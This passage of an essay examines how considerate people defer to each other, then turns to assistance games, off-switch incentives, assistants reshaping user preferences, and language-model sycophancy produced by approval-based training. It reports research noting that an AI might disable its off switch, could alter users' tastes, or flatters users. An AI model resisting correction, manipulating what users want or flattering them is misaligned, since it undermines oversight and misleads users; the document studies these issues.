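The case against starts with love that the other person can't notice, such as a daughter's love for a father she has sat with for years and who no longer knows that anyone is there. He can't feel seen, yet her love doesn't seem to fall short. Setiya's view easily accounts for this. Diehl can reply that something is missing between them, and the daughter would probably agree, but that is a loss for both of them rather than a defect in her attention. The hospital example may therefore show only that expressions of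 love have to reach the other person, not that love itself has to.

Diehl's requirement is also weaker than conditional concern. A can put B in a position to feel seen without knowing whether B cares in return, so A can love B first. Even a follower of Murdoch has a practical reason to show their love, because if B's concern is conditional and A loves B without showing it, B may care less and less about A.

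## What experiments show about considerate people choosing together

In most of the examples so far, A and B knew each other's tastes. Real diners have to rely on what the other person says, and considerate people often say that they don't mind. Experiments on shared meals and films suggest that people say this more often because they feel inhibited about stating a preference than because their preference is weak, though the experiments seldom measure whether anyone gets stuck trying to decide.

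### The trip to Abilene

The best-known account of the problem is an anecdote in *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974). Harvey, his wife and her parents were playing dominoes in Coleman, Texas, on a July Sunday when it was 104 degrees Fahrenheit outside. His father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to a cafeteria in Abilene, in a car without air conditioning, and everyone agreed. They came home four hours later, hot and dusty after a bad meal, and discovered that none of them had wanted to go.

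| Person | Before the trip | Reason given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Father-in-law | Proposed it | Thought the visitors might be bored |
| Wife | Called it a great idea | Wanted to be sociable and keep Harvey happy |
| Harvey | Said it sounded good | Wanted to satisfy the other three |
| Mother-in-law | Said of course she wanted to go | Thought the others were keen, and felt pressured |

Direct concern is enough to produce such a trip if people are wrong about each other's tastes. Suppose the trip is worth −1 to each of the four family members and staying home is worth 0, but each believes the trip is worth 1 to each of the others. If they give each other's private utility a weight of 0.5, each values the trip at −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so they all agree to go. Its true value to each of them is −1 − 3 × 0.5 = −2.5. With these numbers, the family goes to Abilene if the weight is above one third.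 A couple would go only if the weight were above 1, because each would be counting the supposed gain of only one other person.

The story depends on Harvey's memory, and his relatives explained themselves only after a miserable afternoon, when anyone who had liked the idea had little reason to admit it.

Harvey himself puts less weight on kindness. He thinks people become anxious about acting on their beliefs because they imagine disastrous consequences, which also give them an excuse not to act. This explanation fits his second case better than his first. At a company called Ozyx, the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager each told a consultant privately that an expensive project would fail. They then praised it in a meeting and funded it for another year. The vice-president expected to lose his job if he objected, while the president worried about bad publicity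 and the vice-president's ulcer. So people can do what nobody wants out of fear as well as consideration.

### When a group misjudges its own wishes

Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. People privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold a different one. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes towards tattooed teachers, argues that researchers must measure this gap directly, by comparing what people privately think with what they believe others think. Showing that people follow a perceived norm is not enough, because they may have perceived it correctly. By this standard, the trip to Abilene is only a plausible case, since nobody asked the four travellers for their private views before they left.

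The size of the gap can also mislead. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, describes the usual measure, the difference between a person's own attitude and their estimate of other people's. Suppose one man's attitude to leave is 6 (strongly positive) and he guesses that other men's is 4 (slightly positive), while a second man's attitude is 5 and his guess is 3. Both gaps are two points, but only the second man thinks that other men aren't even slightly in favour, so he has more reason to keep quiet.

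People don't always misjudge others' views in the same direction either. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compared actual and perceived opinion in eleven countries. In seven of them, people underestimated how many others think climate change is mainly human-caused, by about 12 percentage points in Brazil and about 1 in Canada. In the other four, people overestimated it, by about 17 points in China.

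People understand that others may say one thing and think another. In an experiment in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants predicted what members of a group would privately think and publicly say about a blue design and a yellow one. When a popular person had influenced the discussion, participants expected the others to vote for yellow while still privately favouring blue. They did not expect this split when the speakers were anonymous. Harvey's family presumably understood this too, but they were part of the conversation and took each other's enthusiasm at face value.

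Discussion doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* considers people who act on the plan they think they would agree on if they talked it over. Students at a party may plan to drink heavily because each believes the others want to, though they would all rather watch a film. A conversation might reveal this, but if each student says what they think the others expect to hear, they will still agree to drink heavily.

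### Asking a friend where to eat

Marketing researchers Peggy Liu and Kate Min studied how people answer when a friend asks them directly what they want. They got the idea from their own conference dinners. As Korde and Langlois (2021) recount in *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?*, somebody would email the group to ask where to eat, and everyone else would reply that anywhere was fine.

Liu and Min describe one of their studies in The Conversation's *Decision-making experts explain how to avoid arguments over where to get dinner*. They approached pairs of people walking together on a university campus and randomly picked one of each pair to text the other a dinner invitation, offering a choice of two named restaurants. Many of the invited friends replied that either was fine, although the researchers learned separately that they had a preference. The inviters almost always wanted their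 friend to name a restaurant.

Liu and Min found the same mismatch with films and museums. Korde and Langlois report that it also appeared in groups and between people who knew each other only through a mutual friend.

So friends who said "either is fine" often had a preference, but to tell how strong it was, the researchers would have to know what the friends would have given up to get their choice.

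People preferred to spend time with friends who named a choice, but the friends themselves believed they were more likable when they were open to anything. Wanting to seem easygoing is a different motive from wanting the other person to have a good meal, though both lead people to say they are open to anything.

The person asking may have mixed motives too. Korde and Langlois say that people often ask to avoid responsibility for the decision, and the friend then hands it back. They also report that people with a strong preference of their own are an exception, and are happy to hear that their friend doesn't mind. We would expect this from people who asked mainly out of politeness, but also from people who care about their friend. For example, if we triple A's numbers in the restaurant table and keep A's weight on B at 0.5, A chooses burgers even after hearing B's true tastes, so A gains little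 from asking.

Liu and Min also found that the person inviting can usually get a clear answer by adding "I don't like deciding!" This suggests that many friends hold back for fear of imposing, because they speak up once they know an answer would be welcome. But friends who want to be liked would also speak up once they knew this, so the result fits that motive equally well.

### What listeners make of "I have no preference"

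In *You Must Have a Preference*, Kim, Zwebner and colleagues (2022) reported six studies, some with real decisions and some with hypothetical ones, of people who have to choose after someone tells them "I have no preference." They found that listeners believe the speaker has a preference and isn't disclosing it, which makes the decision harder and makes listeners like the speaker less. Listeners also guess that the hidden preference differs from their own, so they choose something they like less and then enjoy it less. People who say they have no preference don't expect any of these effects.

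The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. In CU Boulder's *Should we see 'Barbie' or 'Oppenheimer?'* (2023), Alix Barasch, one of the researchers, calls the drop in liking tiny but thinks repeated annoyance can add up.

Guessing that the other person has different tastes can hurt both people if the guess is wrong. Suppose B has the same tastes as A but says "I don't mind". If A believed this, they would eat burgers, worth 3 to each. But if A suspects that B has the tastes in the original restaurant table, then with a weight of 0.5, A chooses Italian food, worth 2.5 to each. A has given up a favourite meal for B's sake, although B would have preferred burgers too.

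In an interview with Lanzrath and Holz (2023), *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters*, Kim and colleagues explain that they found stronger effects among listeners whose own preferences were weak. Direct concern predicts this. If A prefers burgers to Italian food by 0.5 and gives B a weight of 0.5, A switches only if A guesses that B prefers Italian food by more than 1. If A prefers burgers by just 0.05, a guess of slightly more than 0.1 is enough. So when A's preference is weak, wrongly suspecting even a weak opposite preference in B can lead to a choice that suits neither.

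The researchers expected people to believe a close companion more readily, but closeness made no difference. They suggest even someone who knows a partner's general tastes can't be sure what the partner feels like eating today. They say a more thorough test would recruit real friends, relatives and couples, so it is too early to conclude that long-married people are just as suspicious.

Barasch reports that listeners dislike the speaker because they don't believe the speaker has no preference, not because deciding is hard. If the speaker seems sincere, listeners like them no less but still find the decision harder. Hidden preferences don't explain this added difficulty, because a listener who believes the speaker should be able to pick their own favourite. The listener may still want the speaker to have a good evening and not know what would make it good, or may dislike being the only one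 to blame if it goes badly.

### Feeling responsible for someone else's evening

In seven experiments described in George Mason University's *Why choosing stuff to share is an ordeal* (2026), Sharaya Jones and Margaret Campbell randomly assigned more than 2,000 participants in total to choose something for themselves, for another person or to share. Those choosing something to share felt more anxious than the others. This anxiety was associated with feeling responsible and with lacking confidence that they could please both people. It was stronger when they didn't know the other person's tastes, or knew only that those tastes differed from their own.

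Jones says that sharing changes the emotions around the decision without making it harder, since people still choose between the same options. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues, because the two teams made different comparisons. Jones and Campbell compared choosing for two with choosing for one. Kim and colleagues compared listeners who heard "no preference" with listeners who heard a definite preference, and all of them were choosing for two.

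Anxious choosers picked safer options, such as a wine described as the most popular or a snack assortment with something for everyone. A popular wine is easy to defend if a guest dislikes it, but it is also more likely to please a guest whose tastes are unknown. We therefore can't tell from the choice of wine alone whether avoiding blame or pleasing the guest matters more to the chooser.

Two other studies suggest that knowing more about the other person's tastes helps. *Better to Go Together or Not?* (2021), an interview from the American Marketing Association, describes a two-week field study in an art gallery, where people enjoyed a shared visit more when they were clear about their partner's preference. Wang (2024) reports in a conference poster that joint decisions become easier when one person rejects an unpopular option, particularly in more established relationships. Their companion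 then knows one option to avoid, even without knowing what they want.

### Delay, or a quick and mediocre choice?

These experiments provide little evidence about how often deference causes delay. Liu and Min's campus study looked at a single reply, so it could not show two people passing the question back and forth. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Jones and Campbell found effects on what people chose and how they felt about it. Their participants reached decisions but settled for something they liked less or something safe. Harvey's family, too, agreed on Abilene after only a few sentences.

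Recordings of real conversations could provide better evidence about delay. UConn Today's *How People Communicate About Shared Decisions Can Shape the Outcome, Satisfaction* (2026) describes how Kelley Wight and colleagues analysed nearly 200 of them. Married couples, friends, siblings, and parents with their children let the researchers listen while they shopped. Those in stores spent their own money, while those online received a gift card.

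The researchers found four patterns of conversation, which AMA's *What Brands Can Learn from Consumers' Language During Purchase Decisions* sets out:

- Coordination: one person asks a question or shares information so that the two understand each other.
- Contrast: one person answers with an alternative or a different view.
- Build: one person agrees and adds to the other's idea.
- One-sided: one person discusses the decision while the other replies "okay" or "whatever you want".

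Pairs who built on each other's ideas were more satisfied with both the choice and the relationship, while persuasion and coordination were associated with lower satisfaction. UConn Today reports the link to lower satisfaction for only some forms of coordination. Coordination includes asking what the other person wants, but these results don't show that asking makes people less satisfied, because the researchers observed the conversations and did not assign people to talk in a particular way. Two people with different tastes have more to ask about and argue over, and they may be less satisfied because they wanted different things.

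The shoppers often moved back and forth between searching for options and evaluating them, but this doesn't show that deference was the cause. Some pairs bought nothing, which doesn't count as a stalled decision if nothing in the shop was worth the money. The main results concern satisfaction, so they don't show whether saying "whatever you want" slowed anyone's decision.

Weak preferences may cause delay even when politeness plays no part. Sela and Simonson (2025) review research on individual choice in *The feeling of preference* and report that people who don't feel they have a preference are more likely to hedge or put off choosing. Two such people might seem too considerate to decide when each would have been slow to decide alone. Researchers could check this by timing each person's decision alone as well as the joint one.

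### Do people reason through the layers?

None of the studies reported here isolates nested concern. To isolate it, researchers would need to vary how much B cares about A's satisfaction while keeping B's tastes the same. Direct concern for each other, combined with not knowing each other's tastes, could explain the meals, films and wines people chose.

Choices alone may not be enough to settle the question, because nested and direct concern often lead a pair to the same choices. The two can differ if people who care more about their companion care less about their own food, as Simon and colleagues assume. An experimenter could tell A, at random, either that B cares a great deal about A's enjoyment or that B hardly cares. There are then three possible results:

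- With direct concern and fixed weights, A's choice should stay the same.
- With nested concern of the kind Simon and colleagues describe, A should move towards A's own favourite on hearing that B is devoted.
- With conditional concern, A should move towards B's favourite, because B's devotion makes A care more about B.

The last two effects could cancel out, so the experimenter would also have to measure whether A's concern for B had changed.

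The existing experiments suggest that people often stop reasoning early. Someone who says "I don't mind" has thought about letting the other person choose freely, but seems to overlook that the other person wants to please them and so needs to know what they like. A commenter on *Taking into account another's preferences* similarly guessed that people take each other's wants into account but usually forget that the other person is doing the same. A simpler explanation for the oversight could be that speakers are busy trying to seem easygoing.

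Listeners reason a little further, doubting what the speaker said and concluding that the speaker's real preference must differ from their own. These are layers of belief, and they don't show that listeners also value the speaker's pleasure in their enjoyment. One commenter in the forum discussion did report that further layer, describing being happy because a partner, Maia, was happy that the commenter was happy.

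Barasch's finding about sincere speakers gives some support to the forum remark that people care about each other's happiness rather than each other's utility functions. If A cared only about satisfying B's preferences, and believed that B had none, A could order burgers without hesitating. But if A cares about B's happiness, A still has a reason to hesitate, because B may not know in advance which meal B will enjoy.

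The support is weak, because a fear of being blamed would produce the same hesitation. In most of these studies, people prefer what they expect to enjoy, so helping a friend get what they prefer usually also helps them enjoy themselves. A better test would separate preference from enjoyment. Suppose B wants to see a harrowing documentary that B won't enjoy, and A has no interest in either that film or the comedy showing next door. If A buys tickets for the documentary, A is acting on B's preference, but if A buys tickets for the comedy because B will have a better time, A cares more about B's happiness.

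## AI assistants whose goal is what their user wants

Someone who buys cinema tickets for a friend also has their own tastes to weigh. Engineers could build an AI assistant with none, whose only goal is to satisfy the preferences of its principal, the person it acts for. This assistant would defer completely, like the two people who couldn't decide because each deferred to the other. It could still act, because its principal normally has preferences and doesn't defer back.

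### Who knows what in an assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person act and infers what the person is trying to achieve. Used alone, this method has two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot, which would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are.

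In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what happens and on θ, a description of what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. Because the reward depends on the true θ, both gain when the robot learns it, so the human has a reason to teach the robot.

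In one of their examples, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes a large batch without further guidance. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value of human's items | Robot then makes | Value of robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
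| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

A human working alone would make two staples, but with the robot watching, the human should make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The game has no preference loop, even though both players receive the same reward. θ describes what the human wants from the world and stays fixed, so we can work out the human's satisfaction without knowing the robot's.

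### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot with this goal would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for permission, a rational human allows the plan only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Asking would still be better than acting at once if it took up some of the human's time, as long as that time was worth less than 4.

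The robot gains by waiting because it learns something about the plan from the human's decision. If lightning might switch it off at random, it would learn nothing from being switched off, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to the lightning.

This reason to wait disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure its plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and does worse by waiting for one who sometimes presses the switch by mistake. An uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting in the example is still worth 5. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once.

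Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = σ²·s − |μ|·p

Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of permitting the plan rises with the plan's value, and p is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If s is positive, more uncertainty raises the gain from waiting. A less reliable human can make Δ negative, which is sometimes the right result. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

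Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful. The model also assumes the robot can learn only from the human's decision. According to the paper, a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have and for everything it might later learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduces the calculation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. The method also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational.

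*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) then increased the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The AssistanceZero method instead learns to predict the goal and the player's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated player, it built about 27% of the house and reduced the player's own actions from about 200 to 158.

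Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 1.7 to an assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper, and 4.0 to an expert human helper. Players were impressed that the assistant removed similar blocks after they broke one or two misplaced ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried to rescue the standard method by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. An assistant rewarded this way no longer shares its user's goal. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

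They suggest training language models the same way, but have not tested this. A second model would play a user with a task, and a third would judge whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the task.

Being uncertain doesn't always make a robot correctable, however. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand in a tower, and the human wants one of two shapes, which we can call P and Q. For P, the next block must go at the side. For Q, it can go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone and chooses at random between equally good moves. A block at the side is therefore certain if the human wants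 P and has a 50% chance if the human wants Q. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in P. After seeing a block at the side, its belief in P is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks Q is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes Q. If the human had put a block on top, the robot would also have completed Q. Whenever the robot's initial belief in P is below one third, a human who wants P cannot get it.

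The robot can solve this by assuming that the human is trying to be understood. Somebody who wants Q can rule out P by putting the block on top, so a block at the side suggests P. The robot now reasons about a human who reasons about a simpler robot, which in turn assumes that the human is working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that further layers are unnecessary in tasks where one action can reveal the goal. Like the driver flashing headlights, the robot can stop after a few layers because each layer is a belief about a goal that stays the same.

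Critics of this approach worry that people may not be trying to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that assumes they are gives them more control over it, even when the assumption is wrong, because it responds more to what they do.

### When the user cares about the assistant

A loop can form if the user cares about the assistant's satisfaction. For example, some users might ask an assistant which task it would enjoy, or hesitate to interrupt it. The equations below use the same method as those for two people, but they are not from any of the works cited here.

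Let h be the user's private utility and c the user's concern weight on the assistant. If the assistant wants exactly what the user wants, their total utilities are

U_R = U_H

U_H = h + c·U_R

Replacing U_R with U_H gives U_H = h/(1 − c). If 0 ≤ c < 1, the loop only rescales h, so the user and the assistant both rank the options by h, and the assistant's complete deference is harmless.

At c = 1, there is a solution only if h is zero for every option. In that case, the user and the assistant only defer to each other, and neither contributes a preference of their own. A commenter on *Taking into account another's preferences* thought that utilities could actually explode in AI systems that care about each other's utility functions, and saw this as a possible reason not to design them that way.

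Training may also leave the assistant with tendencies of its own, such as a preference for writing long reports. If we treat these as a private utility r, then

U_R = r + U_H

U_H = (h + c·r) / (1 − c)

The user's choices now follow h + c·r. Suppose a user is deciding which report to request.

| Option | h | r | User's ranking at c = 0.2 | User's ranking at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
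| Long report | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Once c is above one third, the user asks for the long report, although a short one would suit them better. Because the user is kind, the machine's tendency affects their decision. This can happen even if the machine feels nothing, because the user responds to what they believe r is. A company could exploit this by training its assistant to seem delighted whenever a customer buys an upgrade.

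The user's concern can also mislead an assistant that learns from choices. With c at 0.5, the user keeps requesting long reports. If the assistant assumes these requests follow h alone, it concludes the user likes long reports. If engineers later removed the original tendency, the assistant could still write long reports because it has recorded them as the user's taste.

The off switch becomes less informative for the same reason. Suppose carrying out a plan has an r of 3 for the assistant and c is 0.5. The user then permits any plan with an h above −1.5 to avoid disappointing the assistant, so permission no longer shows that the plan is good for the user.

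Some users may want the assistant to have wishes of its own, as a host may want a shy guest to choose the film. A purely deferential assistant wants to have a wish because its user wants it to have one. But if the user would be equally happy with any wish, the assistant has no basis for forming a particular one. It can pick at random or follow a tendency left by its training. If the user welcomes that tendency as the assistant's own choice, r determines the outcome.

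Designers could remove the loop by making the assistant count only the user's private utility. Then U_R = h and U_H = (1 + c)·h, so both rank the options by h, however large c is. The original assistance game does something similar by fixing θ in advance. Designers would have to separate what users want for themselves from what they want for the assistant's sake, which may be hard. The machine's own tendencies can also still affect the user's choices. If U_R = r + h, those choices give r a weight of c/(1 + c) relative to h.

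### Giving a machine a drive to fulfil preferences

An assistance game gives the machine its goal by definition. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a similar goal might develop more naturally. According to the post, people have an innate drive to fulfil the preferences of those they care about. They simulate what another person would want, and an additional mechanism makes them value that person getting it. The author doesn't care about ball-jointed dolls but is happy when a friend who collects them finds a new one. If the friend lost interest, the author would want to know, so the drive seems to leave room for correction.

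People already need the simulation for everyday cooperation, such as deciding without speaking who takes which end of a table. An AI system that follows instructions well must also predict what people want, so the author suggests that progress in AI capabilities may supply most of what is needed to build a machine that cares about human preferences. If the hypothesis is right about people, c may also rarely be zero, because a user who imagines what an assistant wants might enjoy providing it.

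Several commenters objected that understanding a preference is different from caring about it. One noted that narcissists often know exactly how others feel. Another argued that the difficult part is adding the mechanism that makes a system care. An advanced AI system would also understand "not killing everyone", but we would still have to make it value that. The author replied that simulating others' preferences probably has a simpler natural description than most specific goals, and so may be easier to learn. But the author didn't know which design and reward would produce the drive, and offered the hypothesis as a direction for research. This leaves the objection unanswered, and the post's optimism depends on how hard the mechanism is to add.

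Commenters also disagreed about what would happen if such a machine became powerful. The author thinks that power corrupts people by triggering evolved drives to exploit it, which engineers could leave out of a machine. One commenter replied that power can corrupt without special drives. People learn to care about each other through trades, the commenter argued, and stop learning once they no longer need anyone's cooperation. A machine that had only pretended to care until then would have no reason to start caring.

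The author also warns that it may be fairly easy to make a machine care about one person or a small group, and that the machine might then impose their values on everyone else.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Suppose an assistant chooses what a user watches for a month, and the user's taste adapts to what they see. The made-up numbers below show how much the user would value each kind of viewing.

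| User's taste | Films | Short clips |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 2 |
| After a month of films | 6 | 2 |
| After a month of clips | 1 | 8 |

The assistant shows clips if it wants the user to be as satisfied as possible at the end of the month, and films if it serves the taste the user had at the start. Asking the user afterwards doesn't show which to choose, because the user will prefer whichever they have been watching for the month. This is a preference loop spread over time, because what the assistant should do depends on what the user wants, which depends on what the assistant has already done.

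A commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* describes two forms of "pseudo-niceness" that look like real kindness while a machine is weak. Once it is powerful, a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences as they change could alter people to make them easier to satisfy, and one that sticks to their initial preferences could lock in terrible ones forever. The post's author replied that true niceness would take account of people's wish for their preferences to keep evolving and for painful contradictions between them to be resolved.

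That reply helps if the user has a stable view about how their taste should change. For example, a user who starts out wanting to avoid a clip habit gives the assistant a reason to show films. But if a month of clips also removes that wish, the assistant again has to decide which version of the user to listen to. Adding a preference about that preference only raises the same question one level up, as in Steiner's regress.

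The original assistance game avoids the problem by keeping the human's preference, θ, fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference change from round to round. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. The paper compares the pair's total reward with the total that the best fixed pair of strategies would have produced on the same sequence of preferences.

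If that sequence is fixed before play begins, their efficient learning methods eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

The guarantee fails if preferences can depend on earlier play. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human can send only two signals, and the pair earn 1 point when the assistant names the right preference. In hindsight, a fixed code that ignored the rarest preference would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an adversary who knows how the pair have played can always choose a preference that they have at most a 50% chance of conveying. So on average the pair score at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code, however long they play.

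An assistant that shapes its user's taste poses a different danger from this adversary, because it would push the user towards preferences that are easy to serve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' benchmark would not reveal this, because it takes the preferences that occurred as given. An assistant that had turned a film lover into a satisfied viewer of clips could score very well.

### Should preferences be the target?

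Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should not aim to match preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons. When a person's preferences change, or differ between situations, it is unclear what matching them would mean. A utility function also requires values to be comparable on a single scale, and some may not be.

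Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult because people make systematic mistakes, so a machine has to decide which actions reflect what a person wants and which are errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that favouring simpler explanations of behaviour doesn't solve this problem, or even rule out that a person is trying to frustrate their own preferences.

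They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. These standards might forbid it to change a user's taste just to make the user easier to please, even if the user would later be glad of the change.

This proposal would also remove the loop between user and assistant. If g measures how well an option meets the agreed standards, then U_R = g and U_H = h + c·g, both of which we can calculate directly. A user who cares about the assistant would still give weight to g, so whoever writes the standards gains some influence over that user's choices.

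Defenders of assistance games could reply that θ need not stand for preferences alone. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to contain any information that encodes the shared goal, such as a set of tests that a computer program must pass. It could therefore include a person's values or rules about how to treat that person. This answers the complaint that preferences don't adequately describe what matters to people, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when θ changes.

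Another possible reply is that preferences return when people negotiate the standards, since they will argue for the ones they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good answer, which is that agreeing on how an assistant should behave is different from adding up everybody's wishes, because people with conflicting aims can accept the same rule for different reasons. But someone still has to interpret the rule when a user asks for something its writers did not foresee.

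The off-switch argument also applies to standards. A machine that is certain what a good assistant would do, and thinks its user might be mistaken, has the same reason to resist correction as one that is certain what its user wants. So designers who replace preferences with standards would still need the machine to be uncertain what those standards require.

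## What language models do when they defer to users and to each other

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to win the approval of people who rate their answers, which is a rougher target than the one given to the machine in an assistance game. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can become sycophantic, tending to agree with its users or flatter them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

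### How training on approval produces agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour.

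In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how this affects agreement. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a user states a false belief and every answer that endorses it scores g points more than every answer that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(βg).

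If βg is 1, a model that endorsed the belief half the time will endorse it 73% of the time after training. A model that endorsed it 1% of the time will rise to 2.7%, so the bias matters most where the model was already unsure. If corrections score higher, g is negative and the same training makes endorsements rarer.

To see how often g is positive, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made endorsement more common on the questions where endorsements had scored higher,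 and rarer on the others.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because those answers sound supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer.

None of this is a preference loop, because influence runs only from the raters' judgements to the model. A loop could form over several generations of models if agreeable chatbots taught people to expect agreement and those people's ratings then trained the next chatbots.

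### Effects on judgement and relationships

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 prompts. Of these, 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

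The researchers also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done and the other did not. People whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

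The other version of the chatbot disapproved of users' actions. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm done by endorsement from the good done by criticism.

In a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. By the end, the agreeable chatbot's users were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot's users, but spent no less time with other people.

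This differs from the downward spiral in which two people underestimate each other's concern, because the agreeable chatbot had no significant effect on how well its users felt other people understood them. It made them feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, so their friends compared less favourably. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

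Sycophancy is less common in ordinary use, at least by one developer's count. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do. A Claude model graded the conversations and classified 9% of them as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. These figures aren't comparable with the 51% above, because Cheng and colleagues picked people whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

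Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships in which the user pushes back. It tested Claude Opus 4.7 by giving it the opening parts of real conversations that had gone wrong with earlier models. On relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data.

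### Asking for advice and getting one's own guess back

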